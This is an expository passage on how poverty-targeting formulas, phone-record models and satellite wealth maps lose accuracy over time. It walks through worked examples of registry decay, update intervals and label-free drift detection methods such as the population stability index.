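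Each participant could submit several models but had to choose one for the final ranking, and nearly half did not choose their best. Of those who could have finished in the top ten with their best submission, only one did.

Despite the first result, scores on the older data were of some use, because a participant who had submitted five models and chosen one at random would have missed the best of them 80 percent of the time. The best model was also identified only afterwards, and some of its lead may have been due to luck. The organisers found that participants who did well on the older data often did well overall, but that small leads frequently disappeared or reversed. A ministry therefore has little reason to expect that a model slightly more accurate than another on pre-crisis data will also be more accurate in the crisis.

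The larger problem was that many of the models were wrong in the same direction, which choosing more carefully would not have solved. Models built on features such as education, housing and employment often implied that poverty had fallen when it had risen. The organisers explain that even employment, which may seem like a fast-changing indicator, can mislead. If people keep their jobs while the buying power of their wages collapses, a model that relies on employment will predict that nothing has changed. Agreement among many models is therefore weak evidence that they are right if they all use the same features.

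Unlike a ministry, the contest's participants did not know which country the data came from, so they could not check their predictions against news of a recession. The organisers recommend that analysts check predictions against GDP and labour-market figures and their own knowledge of the country, instead of choosing a model by its score alone.

### Small cash transfers in Togo

Phone records change every day, so they might reveal changes in living standards that roofs do not. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces*, using a randomised trial of Novissi, a cash programme in rural Togo during the pandemic. Novissi paid men $13 and women $15.50 a month for five months. It was open to people registered in the country's 100 poorest cantons whose phone records suggested that they lived on less than $1.25 a day. Of the 49,083 who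 qualified and registered in the first three months, the researchers had randomly assigned 27,673 to receive the money at once. The others received it later and did not know in advance that it was coming.

In May 2021, before the second group had received anything, interviewers surveyed people from both groups by phone and obtained 9,511 usable responses. The researchers then tried to reproduce the survey results from phone records alone. They trained one set of models on a survey from before the payments and another on the May survey, used each to predict the welfare of nearly everyone in the trial, and compared the predictions for the two groups. The 2023 version by Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, which has the same title, gives the effects in standard deviations:

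| Outcome | Survey | Phone models trained before the payments | Phone models trained on the May survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.064 | −0.003 | 0.005 |
| Mental health | 0.072 | no data | 0.028 |
| Perceived economic status | 0.040 | −0.013 | 0.001 |
| All outcomes combined | 0.061 | no data | 0.015 |

The survey effects are small, and the effect on perceived status is only marginally significant, but the gains in food security and mental health are unlikely to be due to chance. The phone estimates for food security are near zero, and precise enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain why they differ from the survey results. An evaluator who relied on phone records would have concluded that the money did little or nothing, like someone who judged the Kenyan transfers by night lights.

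A proxy means test did no better. The May survey also asked about the possessions and other characteristics that Togo's formula uses to predict consumption. The two groups' predicted consumption differed by only $0.002 a day, and the average among people who had not yet been paid was $1.31. The researchers expected this, because the formula measures long-term poverty and the payments totaled only about $70. A family could spend that on food without any change in what it owned.

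The failure of the phone models is more surprising, because the cash did change how people used their phones. In her dissertation, *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data*, Aiken (2024) reports that 35 percent of the 824 features differed significantly between the two groups. Recipients made more calls, for instance, and used their phones on more days. But these changes were tiny, none larger than about 0.07 standard deviations, and phone use was only weakly related to food security. The model trained on the May survey explained 0.8 percent of the variation in food security.

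Such a weak model would miss the effect even if its relation to food security were stable. If the cash changed people's phone use only by the amount normally associated with that improvement in food security, the predicted effect would be roughly the true effect multiplied by R-squared, or 0.064 × 0.008 = 0.0005 standard deviations. The standard error of the phone estimate was 0.013, about 25 times as large. The single question about meat understated the rise in poverty for the same reason, but by much less.

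Geography helps to explain why phone data predicts poverty better than it predicts food security. Phone records show which towers a person's calls pass through, and poverty in Togo is concentrated in certain cantons. For the proxy means test, the variation between cantons was 8 to 15 times the variation within them, compared with 1.3 to 2.1 times for food security and the other measures of short-term welfare. A model can therefore predict poverty well largely by learning where poor people live, but where they live doesn't change when they receive a cash payment.

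Among the phone records, only those of mobile money clearly showed the payments, which arrived through that service. A model that used these records could identify almost perfectly who had been paid, but without them it did barely better than chance. The researchers left mobile money out of their welfare models because the programme had directly changed how people used it. Since mobile money use also predicts wealth, a model that included it might have treated the payment itself as a sign that the recipient was rich.

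J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* suggests that larger payments might be easier to detect. The published study also reports a more immediate solution, which is to combine the phone predictions with survey data collected after the payments. When the researchers did this, the estimated effects were similar to those from the survey.

### Updating Colombia's social registry

If a formula misses a crisis, the obvious response is to update the registry. In *Shooting a Moving Target*, Beuermann, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) tested how much this would have helped in Colombia. The social registry there covers about half the population, and families can ask to be surveyed again when their circumstances change. The researchers phoned a random sample of 4,049 registered families and asked about their income, possessions and work in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

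The share of families whose main earner lost a job during the year rose from 31 percent in 2019 to 55 percent in 2020. Losing a job cut income per person by nearly half on average and raised the chance of extreme poverty by 13 percentage points. All three years of data come from a single round of interviews, so they depend on how well people remembered their earnings and possessions.

Beuermann and colleagues fitted a proxy means test to 2019 data for half the families, to predict income instead of consumption, and used it to choose recipients from the other half. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The test left out about 30 percent of extremely poor families in 2019 and 35 percent in 2020. The share of other families it selected stayed at about 29 percent. By 2021, as incomes recovered, the share of extremely poor families it left out had returned to about its 2019 level.

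Recording the possessions that families had lost made almost no difference, because most of the newly poor still had what they had owned before. This is perhaps because a refrigerator is hard to sell when many other families also need cash. A completely up-to-date registry could therefore still miss them. This result applies to a sudden fall in income. Updating may be more useful over a longer period, when households have had time to acquire possessions or split up.

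Two other changes did help. The first was to keep the old scores but accept families with predicted incomes up to 1.3 times the extreme poverty line, which cut the exclusion error by almost half. It also let in more families that were not extremely poor, and because the budget was fixed, each payment became smaller. The net benefit depends on how much more a dollar is worth to a very poor family than to a slightly richer one. Social welfare rose by 21 percent when the researchers gave the poorest a high weight, but the gain disappeared when they used a lower one.

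The second change was to add information about job losses and other recent shocks to the formula, so that it could estimate how far a family's income had moved from its usual level. This reduced exclusion errors and raised welfare by 12 percent, with the same high weight on the poorest. There was still a gain when the researchers allowed for people who would falsely claim to have lost a job or hide a new one. Keeping payments at their original size would require 8 percent more money with the job data, compared with 36 percent more with the higher threshold.

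The job data helped partly because the new formula admitted more families in a bad year. When Beuermann and colleagues held the number of recipients fixed, the new formula made about as many errors on average as the old one. It still raised welfare when places were scarce, because more of the money went to families with very low incomes.

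## How quickly accuracy falls when surveys and censuses are old

Colombia's crisis was too short for most families to change what they owned. Over five or ten years, families have children, split up, move and replace their roofs, and a registry that nobody updates becomes steadily less accurate. In *Moving targets*, Aiken and colleagues used national surveys from four African countries over ten years and found that the error rate of proxy means tests rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update.

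### Testing an old formula on a later survey

The test needs panel surveys, in which interviewers return to the same households and measure their consumption each time. Suppose they visited in 2010 and again in 2016. An analyst fits a formula to the 2010 data, uses it to choose the households that a programme would pay in 2016, and compares them with the households that had the lowest measured consumption that year.

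Because the surveys record each household's characteristics in both years, the analyst can vary the age of the formula and the age of the records separately. If the analyst applies the 2010 formula to the 2016 characteristics, any extra error comes from the age of the formula (model decay). Applying it to the 2010 characteristics also includes the error from old records (data decay), as happens when officials score an old registry with an old formula.

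With a current formula and current records, the average error rate in the four countries was 42.4 percent. At an increase of 1.7 percentage points a year, it would reach 52.6 percent after a delay of six years, so a programme with one place for each poor household would miss about 53 of every 100 poor households instead of 42. In a later version of the study, Aiken and colleagues used data from six countries and found an increase of 1.5 to 1.9 points a year, or 9 to 11 points over six years.

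Governments typically wait five to eight years between updates, and Aiken and colleagues expect this to reduce accuracy by 19 to 32 percent. These percentages appear to be relative to the starting error rate of 42.4 percent, because eight years of decay adds 13.6 points, which is 32 percent of that rate.

For a programme that covers 30 percent of households, a lottery would have an error rate of 70 percent, compared with an average of 37 percent for an up-to-date formula in the six countries. At the average rate of decay, this 33-point advantage shrinks to about 23 points after six years, which is a serious loss but still leaves the formula much more accurate than a lottery.

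The study gives one figure for both exclusion and inclusion errors, which implies that the simulated programme has a fixed number of places. The test therefore measures how well a formula ranks households, not how well it counts the poor. If cheaper phones raised every household's predicted consumption by the same proportion, the ranking and the error rate would stay the same, but the formula would count too few people as poor. Much of the asset drift in the dispute over African growth could therefore occur without adding to the 1.7 points.

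### Outdated records and outdated formulas

Data decay, which comes from old records, contributed about three times as much to the loss of accuracy as model decay, which comes from an old formula. Of the 10.2 points added over six years, about 7.7 would come from data decay and 2.5 from model decay. A broken link between possessions and poverty explains only part of the model decay. Aiken and colleagues attribute model decay to drift in the joint distribution of poverty and household characteristics, which also changes when a characteristic simply becomes more common.

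An outdated record can make a prediction wrong even when the formula is right. Under the invented formula from the beginning, a family of six with a metal roof and no refrigerator has a predicted consumption of $2.41 a day, which is below the programme's limit of $2.50. If two grown children leave home, the prediction for the remaining four should be $3.06, and the family should no longer qualify. But if the registry still lists six members, the prediction stays at $2.41 and the family keeps a place that a poorer one could have had.

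Household membership can change quickly. Chaudhary (2026), in *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale*, used North Carolina's voter rolls to measure how long a record of who lives together stays correct, starting with 3.6 million registered voters in 2016. Two years later, the 2016 data still contained the current addresses of 95 percent of those who remained registered. Among the people whose current addresses it contained, the list of fellow residents was exactly right for 70 percent. After eight years, the figures were 83 and 32 percent.

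These percentages don't apply directly to a poverty registry. The rolls leave out children, Americans may move more or less often than families in poor countries, and a proxy means test usually needs the number of household members, not their identities. But a registry could have the same problem, with officials still able to find and pay most families long after the information used to select them had become wrong.

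Updating the records helps only if the new information still indicates who is poor. In the thousand-household example, suppose that a programme has as many places as there are poor households. It ranks households by whether they own a refrigerator and draws lots among those that tie. At the time of the survey, its error rate is 40 percent. The rate after economic growth or a giveaway depends on what officials update:

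| Formula | Ownership records | Error after growth | Error after giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 65% | 40% |
| Old | New | 40% | 67% |
| New | Old | 65% | 90% |
| New | New | 40% | 55% |

After economic growth, new records remove all the added error, because most of the families that bought refrigerators had escaped poverty. A new formula makes no difference, since the relation between refrigerators and poverty has not changed.

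After the giveaway, the old records are better than the new ones because they show which families had a refrigerator before the government handed them out, and nobody's income has changed since then. Updating only the records gives the programme an error rate above 60 percent, which is the rate a lottery would have. Updating only the formula gives an even higher error rate. In the new survey, owning a refrigerator is a sign of poverty, so the new formula favours owners. But the old records list as owners only the families that had refrigerators before the giveaway, most of which are not poor.

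A real formula has many features, so a giveaway that affected one of them would reduce accuracy less than in the example. The example still helps to interpret the result for the African countries, where newer records reduced errors on average. Most of the changes in household characteristics there must still have helped to identify who was poor, as they do after growth. Gifts and subsidies may have made some items misleading, but not enough to outweigh the useful information in the rest.

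Accuracy may fall even further than the estimate suggests, because panel surveys tend to lose households that move or break up, and the old records of those households are the most likely to be wrong.

### How often to pay for an update

According to Aiken, most large government programmes aim to reassess households every two or three years but do so only every five to eight. *Moving targets* recommends updating both the registry and the formula every one to three years in most programmes, to balance the cost of frequent surveys against the larger share of benefits that goes to the wrong households when updates are rare.

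A simplified calculation shows what the best interval depends on. Let C be the cost of updating one household's record, B the yearly benefits paid per registered household, r the yearly rise in the error rate and T the number of years between updates. The survey then costs C/T a year. Error grows steadily from zero to rT above its starting level, so on average rT/2 of the benefits are misdirected because of decay. The total yearly cost per registered household is

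C/T + BrT/2

and it is lowest when T = √(2C/(Br)).

Aiken gives a median cost of $4 per household screened with a proxy means test. Suppose a programme pays $300 a year to 30 percent of registered households, so B is $90, and r is 0.017. The best interval between updates is then 2.3 years. Updating every two years costs $3.53 per registered household per year, including the misdirected benefits, compared with $4.77 for annual updates and $6.62 for updates every eight years.

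The best interval depends on how much the programme pays and how much the survey costs. With benefits of $100 a year instead of $300, it is four years. At the average registry cost of $9.56 per household, it is about three and a half years for the $300 programme. The calculation also treats every dollar that goes to a household above the poverty line as wasted. If such a dollar did half as much good as one paid to a poor household, the best interval at $4 per household would be 3.2 years instead of 2.3. The recommendation of one to three years is therefore reasonable for a programme with substantial benefits and a cheap registry, but a programme with small benefits may have good reason to wait longer.

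Officials can update the records and the formula at different times. In the median country, the consumption survey needed to refit the formula costs only about 4 percent as much as a full registry sweep. If the two kinds of decay add up, refitting recovers a quarter of the lost accuracy. Each dollar spent on refitting would then recover about eight times as much accuracy as a dollar spent on the registry, even though old records cause most of the error. Applying the formula for T to each kind of decay separately implies refitting nearly three times as often as sweeping, for example every year if the government sweeps the registry every three years.

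As the table shows, refitting alone is risky after a large giveaway, because the new formula is based on current possessions while the registry lists old ones. A statistician could avoid this by fitting the new formula to the characteristics recorded in the registry instead of those interviewers see during the survey. In the giveaway example, this would keep the error rate at 40 percent.

Money spent on surveys could instead go directly to poor families. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared the benefits of improving the coverage and accuracy of proxy means tests with those of spending more on the programmes that use them. Aiken finds that targeting typically costs only 1 to 6 percent of the benefits distributed.

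### How well an old census predicts a new one

Poverty maps also rely on old data, usually a census taken once every ten years. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an asset index from one census predicts the same index in the next, for small areas in Malawi (2008 and 2018) and Mozambique (2007 and 2017). Using the earlier values as predictions gave an R-squared of 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique.

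R-squared can be negative because it compares a set of predictions with a very simple alternative, which is to predict the average for every place:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A value of zero means that the predictions are no better than assigning every area the average wealth. In Mozambique, the squared errors were 1.71 times as large as those from assigning every area the 2017 average.

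The old census may still have been useful for finding the poorest areas, because a general rise in the index can make R-squared negative without changing the ranking. Suppose that three villages have index values of 1, 2 and 3 in the first census and 3, 4 and 5 in the second. The ranking is the same and the correlation is perfect, but each prediction is 2 too low. The squared errors add up to 12 and the squared differences from the new average add up to 2, so R-squared is 1 − 12/2 = −5.

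In Mozambique, the average or spread of the index probably changed between the two censuses. Otherwise, an R-squared of −0.71 would require a correlation of only about 0.15 between them, which seems too low for the same places ten years apart. With a correlation of 0.8 and no change in spread, a rise or fall in the average of about 1.1 standard deviations would produce the same R-squared. In Malawi, a change of about 0.4 standard deviations would be enough to produce that country's R-squared. A ministry that uses the old census to rank districts may therefore lose much less accuracy than the R-squared suggests, but one that uses it to estimate their current wealth could be badly wrong.

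### Satellite models trained on old labels

Satellites take new images all the time, so a model trained on an old census can be applied to current images, though earlier models did this poorly. In *KidSat*, Sharma, Yang and colleagues (2024) used surveys and satellite images from 19 African countries to predict the share of children in severe deprivation, a measure that covers health, nutrition and schooling as well as housing. They tested models on places left out of the training data and, separately, on surveys from 2020 to 2022 after training only on earlier years.

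The model that was most accurate in new places had an average error of 18 percentage points there, compared with 29 for simply predicting the average. For the later years, its error was 29 points, compared with 32 for the average, so its advantage shrank from 11 points to 3. The version that Sharma and colleagues had not adjusted to the survey data had an error of 26 points for the later years. Adjusting this model to the older surveys therefore made its predictions of the future worse, although the same adjustment slightly improved predictions from another satellite's images. The later period included the pandemic, so the loss of accuracy may be larger than in ordinary years.

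Zheng and colleagues designed their model, Tempov, to lose less accuracy over time. They first trained it without any wealth data, on three million pairs of Landsat satellite images. Each pair showed the same settlement in different seasons of one year, and the training rewarded the model for producing similar descriptions of both. This taught it to ignore seasonal changes, such as fields turning from green to brown, which could otherwise look like changes in wealth. They then trained it to predict the asset index calculated from census or survey data.

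When the training data came from the same year as the images, Tempov explained 85 to 87 percent of the variation in wealth between areas in Malawi and 73 to 74 percent in Mozambique. Predicting ten-year changes in each area's wealth was harder. Tempov explained 69 percent of the variation in these changes in Malawi and 46 percent in Mozambique, while older models often did little better than chance.

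A model can map wealth well and still fail to detect changes, because most differences between places last for decades and the model may have learned little more than where the towns are. Suppose that wealth has a variance of 1 in each of two years and a correlation of 0.8 between them, so the variance of the change is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. A model that explains 80 percent of the variation in each year has an error variance of 0.2 each time. If the two errors are independent, the error in the estimated change has a variance of 0.4, as large as the variance of the change itself, so the model explains none of the variation in the change.

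The results of 69 and 46 percent required training on full census data, which few countries have for recent years. Zheng and colleagues also trained Tempov on all of the recent census but only 5 percent of the labels from the earlier one. This version explained 31 percent of the variation in wealth changes in Malawi and 29 percent in Mozambique. That is still better than the competing models, but too inaccurate to judge whether a particular village has become richer.

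The results are more encouraging for estimating current wealth. Tempov lost accuracy when the researchers trained it only on an old census and applied it to new images, but it recovered quickly when they added 5 percent of the new census labels. In another test, they started with Malawi's 2008 census and added data from a 2016 survey. With a tenth of the survey, or 144 pairs of images and wealth values, Tempov was about as accurate as the older models with all of it. A country that cannot afford a new census could keep a wealth map reasonably current with a much smaller survey.

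But all these labels are asset indices, so the tests cannot show whether assets still predict consumption as well as they did. If cheaper goods had inflated the index, a model trained on a new sample of asset labels would predict the inflated values. Its measured accuracy would recover even though its estimates of living standards had become worse. Zheng and colleagues want to test the model on consumption and income, but very little public data on either includes locations.

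Tempov's map of wealth changes between 2015 and 2025 generally agrees with trends in national GDP per person in eight African countries. GDP per person fell in four of them, including Nigeria and South Africa, so the predicted index does not just rise everywhere as goods get cheaper. This is mild evidence against severe drift, because the comparison covers only a few countries and uses broad trends instead of amounts.

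Asset and consumption measures can disagree even when both are current. A model in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) predicted an asset index from phone and satellite data and found 83 percent of the units that the index placed in the poorest quarter. But the index itself picked only 17 of the 25 local areas that a poverty headcount selected, so a more accurate model of the index would still miss the other eight.

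### Why the age of the data does not identify the cause

Accuracy can change suddenly and sometimes recover, which an average loss per year hides. In Colombia, the exclusion error rose with the crisis in 2020 rather than with the age of the data. By 2021 it was back to about its initial level, although the formula and records were then two years old.

Accuracy can also fall faster than the African average. *The dynamics of poverty targeting*, by Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, compared a proxy means test in Burkina Faso with community-based targeting, in which villagers choose the poorest households themselves. The test was at first better at identifying households with low consumption, but 12 and 30 months later its advantage was gone. In Aiken's review of such comparisons, proxy means tests have error rates 10 to 13 percent lower than those of community targeting. For a test with an error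 rate of 42.4 percent, that is a lead of about 5 or 6 percentage points. At the African average of 1.7 points a year, the lead would take about three years to disappear, or longer if the villagers' choices also became outdated. The test in Burkina Faso must have lost accuracy faster than that or started with an unusually small lead.

Families often move into and out of poverty, and this may explain much of the loss of accuracy in Burkina Faso, even without any subsidy or change in prices. In another country, the same loss could come from a housing programme, cheaper refrigerators or a new employer. The back-test compares predictions with consumption some years later, so it measures the combined effect of everything that happened in between.

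Separating data decay from model decay narrows down the possible causes of a change but does not identify the cause. A family that bought a metal roof and one that received it from the government both have an outdated record. The relation between roofs and consumption can weaken because a charity pays for roofs or because metal sheets become cheaper. The age of the data is an even poorer guide when the data are older than the ten years that the African surveys covered, as in 2024, when India was still using its 2011 census to allocate houses.

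In Kenya, researchers could attribute the additional tin roofs to GiveDirectly's payments because a lottery had determined which villages received the payments. A panel survey could support a similar comparison if a programme reached only some of the surveyed villages, for reasons unrelated to their wealth. Analysts would also need to know which households received something, what they received and when, but ordinary surveys of possessions do not usually include this information.

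## What can be detected without new data on wealth

Governments need a new consumption survey to measure how much accuracy a poverty formula has lost, but most go years without one. Meanwhile, officials may receive plenty of newer data on household features from registry updates, health surveys, phone companies or satellites. These data can reveal some of the changes that break a formula, but no analysis of them can reveal all.

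### Why features alone are not enough

If an alarm uses only households' features, how often it goes off depends only on P(X). This is true whether it compares averages, tracks the formula's predictions or uses a neural network, because its output is always a function of the features. Suppose two countries have the same P(X), but P(Y | X) has changed since the survey in only one of them. The alarm will go off equally often in both. If it is set to give a false alarm 5 percent of the time, it will detect the change 5 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

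*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) makes a version of this argument about lenders, who may wait years to learn which loans go bad. The income shock in the thousand-household example is a change of this kind, because it altered no entry in the registry. More unlabelled data would not reveal it. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a larger unlabelled sample gives a more precise estimate of P(X) but cannot show which of the possible relations between X and Y holds.

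An analyst can learn more by making an assumption about the change. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, for an arbitrary predictor, accuracy on new data can be calculated only if the assumptions, the old labelled data and the new features together leave one possible P(Y | X). Suppose the registry shows refrigerator ownership falling from 400 to 325 of the 1,000 households. If the analyst assumes that 10 percent of owners and 60 percent of non-owners are still poor, she estimates that 438 households are poor. If she assumes instead that 10 percent of poor households and 60 percent of the others still own a refrigerator, her estimate from the same registry is 550, because only a poverty rate of 55 percent fits.

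*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes an indirect way to track changes in P(Y | X) without labels, by monitoring how many cases fall close to the classifier's dividing line. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that this works only if the change in P(Y | X) also shows up in the classifier's behaviour. The method would miss a drought that made families poorer but left their possessions unchanged, because no family would move closer to the dividing line.

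Gradual changes may be slightly easier to detect. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), an analyst who compares only the first and last periods may see no difference, but can sometimes trace the change through the periods in between. This would be hard with a poverty registry, because the possessions of poor and non-poor households overlap too much to follow the two as separate groups, and a static registry has no data from the periods in between.

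### The population stability index

Banks have long used a simple alarm for changes in P(X). Their credit scorecards resemble proxy means tests, and they cannot check a scorecard's predictions until borrowers have had time to default. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) review the tools in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The most widely used is the population stability index:

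PSI = (p₁ − q₁) × ln(p₁/q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) × ln(p₂/q₂) + …

where q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of people in each category when the bank built the scorecard, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares now. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

At the time of the survey, 40 percent of households in the example owned a refrigerator. After the giveaway, 65.2 percent do, and the index is

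0.252 × ln(0.652/0.4) − 0.252 × ln(0.348/0.6) = 0.26

The index is 0.38 after the fall in prices and 0 after the income shock. It is higher for the price fall than for the giveaway, although the giveaway does more damage to a programme that pays households without refrigerators. It is also 0.38 after economic growth, when the old predictor is still exactly right.

A smaller giveaway would go undetected. If the government gave refrigerators to 100 poor households instead of 252, half of all households would own one and the index would be 0.04. An official who followed the rule of thumb would do nothing, and 100 poor households would lose their benefit.

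Replacing the rule of thumb with a test of statistical significance causes the opposite problem, because in a large sample the test flags changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's 100,000 clients rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15 percent, though hardly anyone would call the scorecard out of date. In a registry of millions of households, such a test would flag nearly every feature.

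The review also describes an outside intervention much like a subsidy. A scorecard rates anyone with more than two credit enquiries in two months as high risk. A new lender then runs a credit check on the whole population for its marketing, which adds an enquiry to everyone's record. The scorecard now rates people as worse risks, though none of them has become one. du Pisanie and colleagues leave such cases aside, and they warn that the index cannot distinguish them from a real change in the bank's customers.

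In practice, alarms of this type are also a poor guide to whether a model has become less accurate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that measures of change in the features correlate only weakly with loss of accuracy. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested an alarm for changed inputs on simulated radio signals. The alarm went off in 43 percent of the periods in one setting where the model's accuracy had not fallen, but in only 13 percent in another where it had fallen badly.

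### Monitoring while the labels are missing

In *Evidence Sufficiency*, Solozobov considers whether several indicators together could do better. He sorts them into seven categories and rates, by judgement rather than measurement, how well each category detects changes in P(X) and in P(Y | X). The paper is about fraud and credit, so the poverty equivalents here are only suggestions.

| Indicator | Possible poverty equivalent | P(X) | P(Y given X) | What it misses |
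|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Spread of predicted consumption | Strong | None | Changes that leave scores as they were |
| Distribution of features | Share of homes with each asset | Strong | None | Changes in what an asset indicates |
| Model uncertainty | Share of households near the cut-off | Moderate | Weak | Confident predictions that are now wrong |
| Disagreement between models | Formulas with and without refrigerators | Moderate | Moderate | Changes that mislead every model alike |
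| Daily operations | Complaints and appeals | Weak | Moderate | Recent changes |
| Early labels | First results of an unfinished survey | Weak | Moderate | Changes among households surveyed late |
| Substitute labels | Villagers' rankings of who is poor | Moderate | Moderate | Errors in the substitute |

The rating for disagreement between models seems too favorable. If the models are fixed, their disagreement depends only on the features, so it can reveal a change in P(Y | X) only when P(X) also changes. After a refrigerator giveaway, formulas that count refrigerators would disagree with formulas that don't about the families that received one. An income shock that left the features unchanged would not affect how much the formulas disagree. The indicators in the last three rows don't have this limit because they use information from outside the features.

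Solozobov tested only the first three categories, using 590,540 online card transactions over 182 days. Solozobov trained a simple classifier to recognise fraud using the first 30 days, then altered the next five 30-day periods in different ways. When Solozobov added random noise to three features, the indicators detected a change in all five periods, whether or not some labels were changed as well. When Solozobov relabelled frauds as legitimate purchases and left the features alone, the indicators detected nothing in any period, even as the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2 percent.

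That failure follows from the design, since the indicators do not use labels. They detected the noise perfectly, but this was an easy test because the noise pushed the stability index of the features to more than 50 times the usual threshold. The size of the signal also did not match the harm. Solozobov measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier catches most frauds and raises few false alarms. In the first period, the noise drove the feature indicator to its worst possible value but barely changed the F1 score, which was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it. In the last period, the relabelling cut the F1 score from 0.142 to 0.008, but none of the indicators changed.

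Solozobov counted a change as detected if the combined indicator differed from its value on an unaltered copy of the same period. Nobody who monitors a real system has such a copy. The companion study of lenders, which used 1.37 million loans from the American company Lending Club with a model trained on loans from 2008, shows why this matters. Borrowers and lending standards changed so much on their own that the alarm reached its "critical" level in 2011 and stayed there until the data ended in 2018. From 2012 it was at its maximum, so no further damage could raise it. If a poverty registry is compared with a survey from eight years earlier, the alarm may well be at its maximum too.

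### Predicting each asset from the others

A more precise check uses the relationships between assets. For each asset in the original survey, the analyst fits a model that predicts whether a household owns it from everything else the household owns. When new data arrive, she compares the predictions with what people actually have. If families have grown richer, they should own more of most things, and the models should still work. If someone has given away refrigerators, more households with few other assets will have one than the model predicts.

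Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 households also have a television at the time of the survey. Of the households with a television, 85 percent have a refrigerator, and of those without one, 10 percent do, which again makes 400 refrigerators.

| | Televisions | Refrigerators expected | Refrigerators in fact | PSI for refrigerators | Poor households in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the survey | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
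| Growth | 800 | 700 | 700 | 0.38 | 250 |
| Giveaway | 400 | 400 | 652 | 0.26 | 400 |
| Cheaper refrigerators | 400 | 400 | 700 | 0.38 | 400 |
| All goods cheaper | 800 | 700 | 700 | 0.38 | 400 |
| Income shock | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 550 |

Unlike the stability index, the check can distinguish growth from a fall in the price of refrigerators. It cannot distinguish growth from a fall in all prices, and it does not detect the income shock at all. It also assumes that growing richer does not change which goods families tend to own together.

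With data on only two assets, an analyst cannot tell which one changed. After the giveaway, a model that estimates televisions from refrigerators would predict 589 televisions where there are 400, which could mean too many refrigerators or too few televisions. With a dozen assets, the errors for refrigerators should stand out, though errors for the other assets will also rise a little because refrigerators help to predict them. She can check this by removing refrigerators and running the test again. If only refrigerators were affected, the remaining assets will predict one another as well as they did before. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) automates a similar search. It trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones and looks at which features the classifier relies on.

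Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021) developed the general form of the check in *Feature Shift Detection*, to identify which sensors in a network an attacker has taken over. They simulated 25 sensors and shuffled the readings of one, so they looked normal on their own but no longer matched those of the others. When the sensors were fairly closely related, the best version of the check found the right sensor in 96 percent of attacks, and 93 percent of the sensors it flagged had been attacked. Tests of each sensor separately found almost none of the attacked sensors. When the sensors were weakly related, the check found the right one in 13 percent of attacks. A giveaway should be easier to detect than these attacks because it also changes how many households own the item.

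The method performed much worse on real data. Kulinski and colleagues tested it on household energy use, gas sensor readings and Covid-19 deaths, all of which drift over time without any attack. At first it reported an attack every time, even when there was none. After they raised the threshold to allow for natural drift, it detected 9 percent of attacks in the energy data, 2 percent in the gas data and none in the Covid data. A more flexible model detected 63 percent in the energy data but identified the right sensor in only 4 percent. Years of ordinary shifts in what families buy could hide the effect of a subsidy in the same way, so the check should work best on data collected shortly before and after the suspected change.

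It is also weaker when several features change together. Kulinski and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only some of the sensors, and they had more trouble locating three altered sensors than one. An Indian scheme house that comes with a toilet, gas and electricity changes several features at once, and these may still predict one another well. They also assume that no sensor influences another, but household assets do influence one another. For example, a family that gets free electricity may then buy a refrigerator with its own money.

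### Do prediction intervals give a warning?

Some models report a range for each prediction, and it would help detect a failing model if that range widened when the model stopped working. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) reports such ranges for satellite estimates of poverty. Its model predicts the average International Wealth Index, an asset score from 0 to 100, in each of about 68,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. For each neighbourhood, it estimates one value that the true score should fall below 5 percent of the time and another that it should fall below 95 percent of the time. The range between the two is a 90 percent interval.

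At first these intervals contained only 79.5 percent of the true scores. Pettersson and colleagues corrected them with conformal prediction. They set aside neighbourhoods with known scores, measured how far each score fell inside or outside its interval, and found the margin that would have brought 90 percent of the scores inside their intervals. They widened every interval by that margin, and coverage in new neighbourhoods rose to 90.0 percent. The median interval was 28.7 points wide. An interval that wide, centred on the average score, would include 40 percent of all neighbourhoods.

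The method guarantees this coverage only if the new neighbourhoods resemble those used to set the margin. They did in the test, because both groups came from the same collection of surveys. Pettersson and colleagues did not test whether intervals from a model trained on earlier years hold in later ones, and they say a margin set in an earlier context will probably no longer fit.

The width of an interval depends only on the satellite images and the fixed margin, so it cannot respond to a change the images do not show. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and true scores fall by 9 points in places that look the same from above. Intervals of the median width would then contain about 73 percent of the true scores, but their width would not change. Even new asset scores would not reveal asset drift, because coverage could stay at 90 percent while the index lost its connection with consumption.

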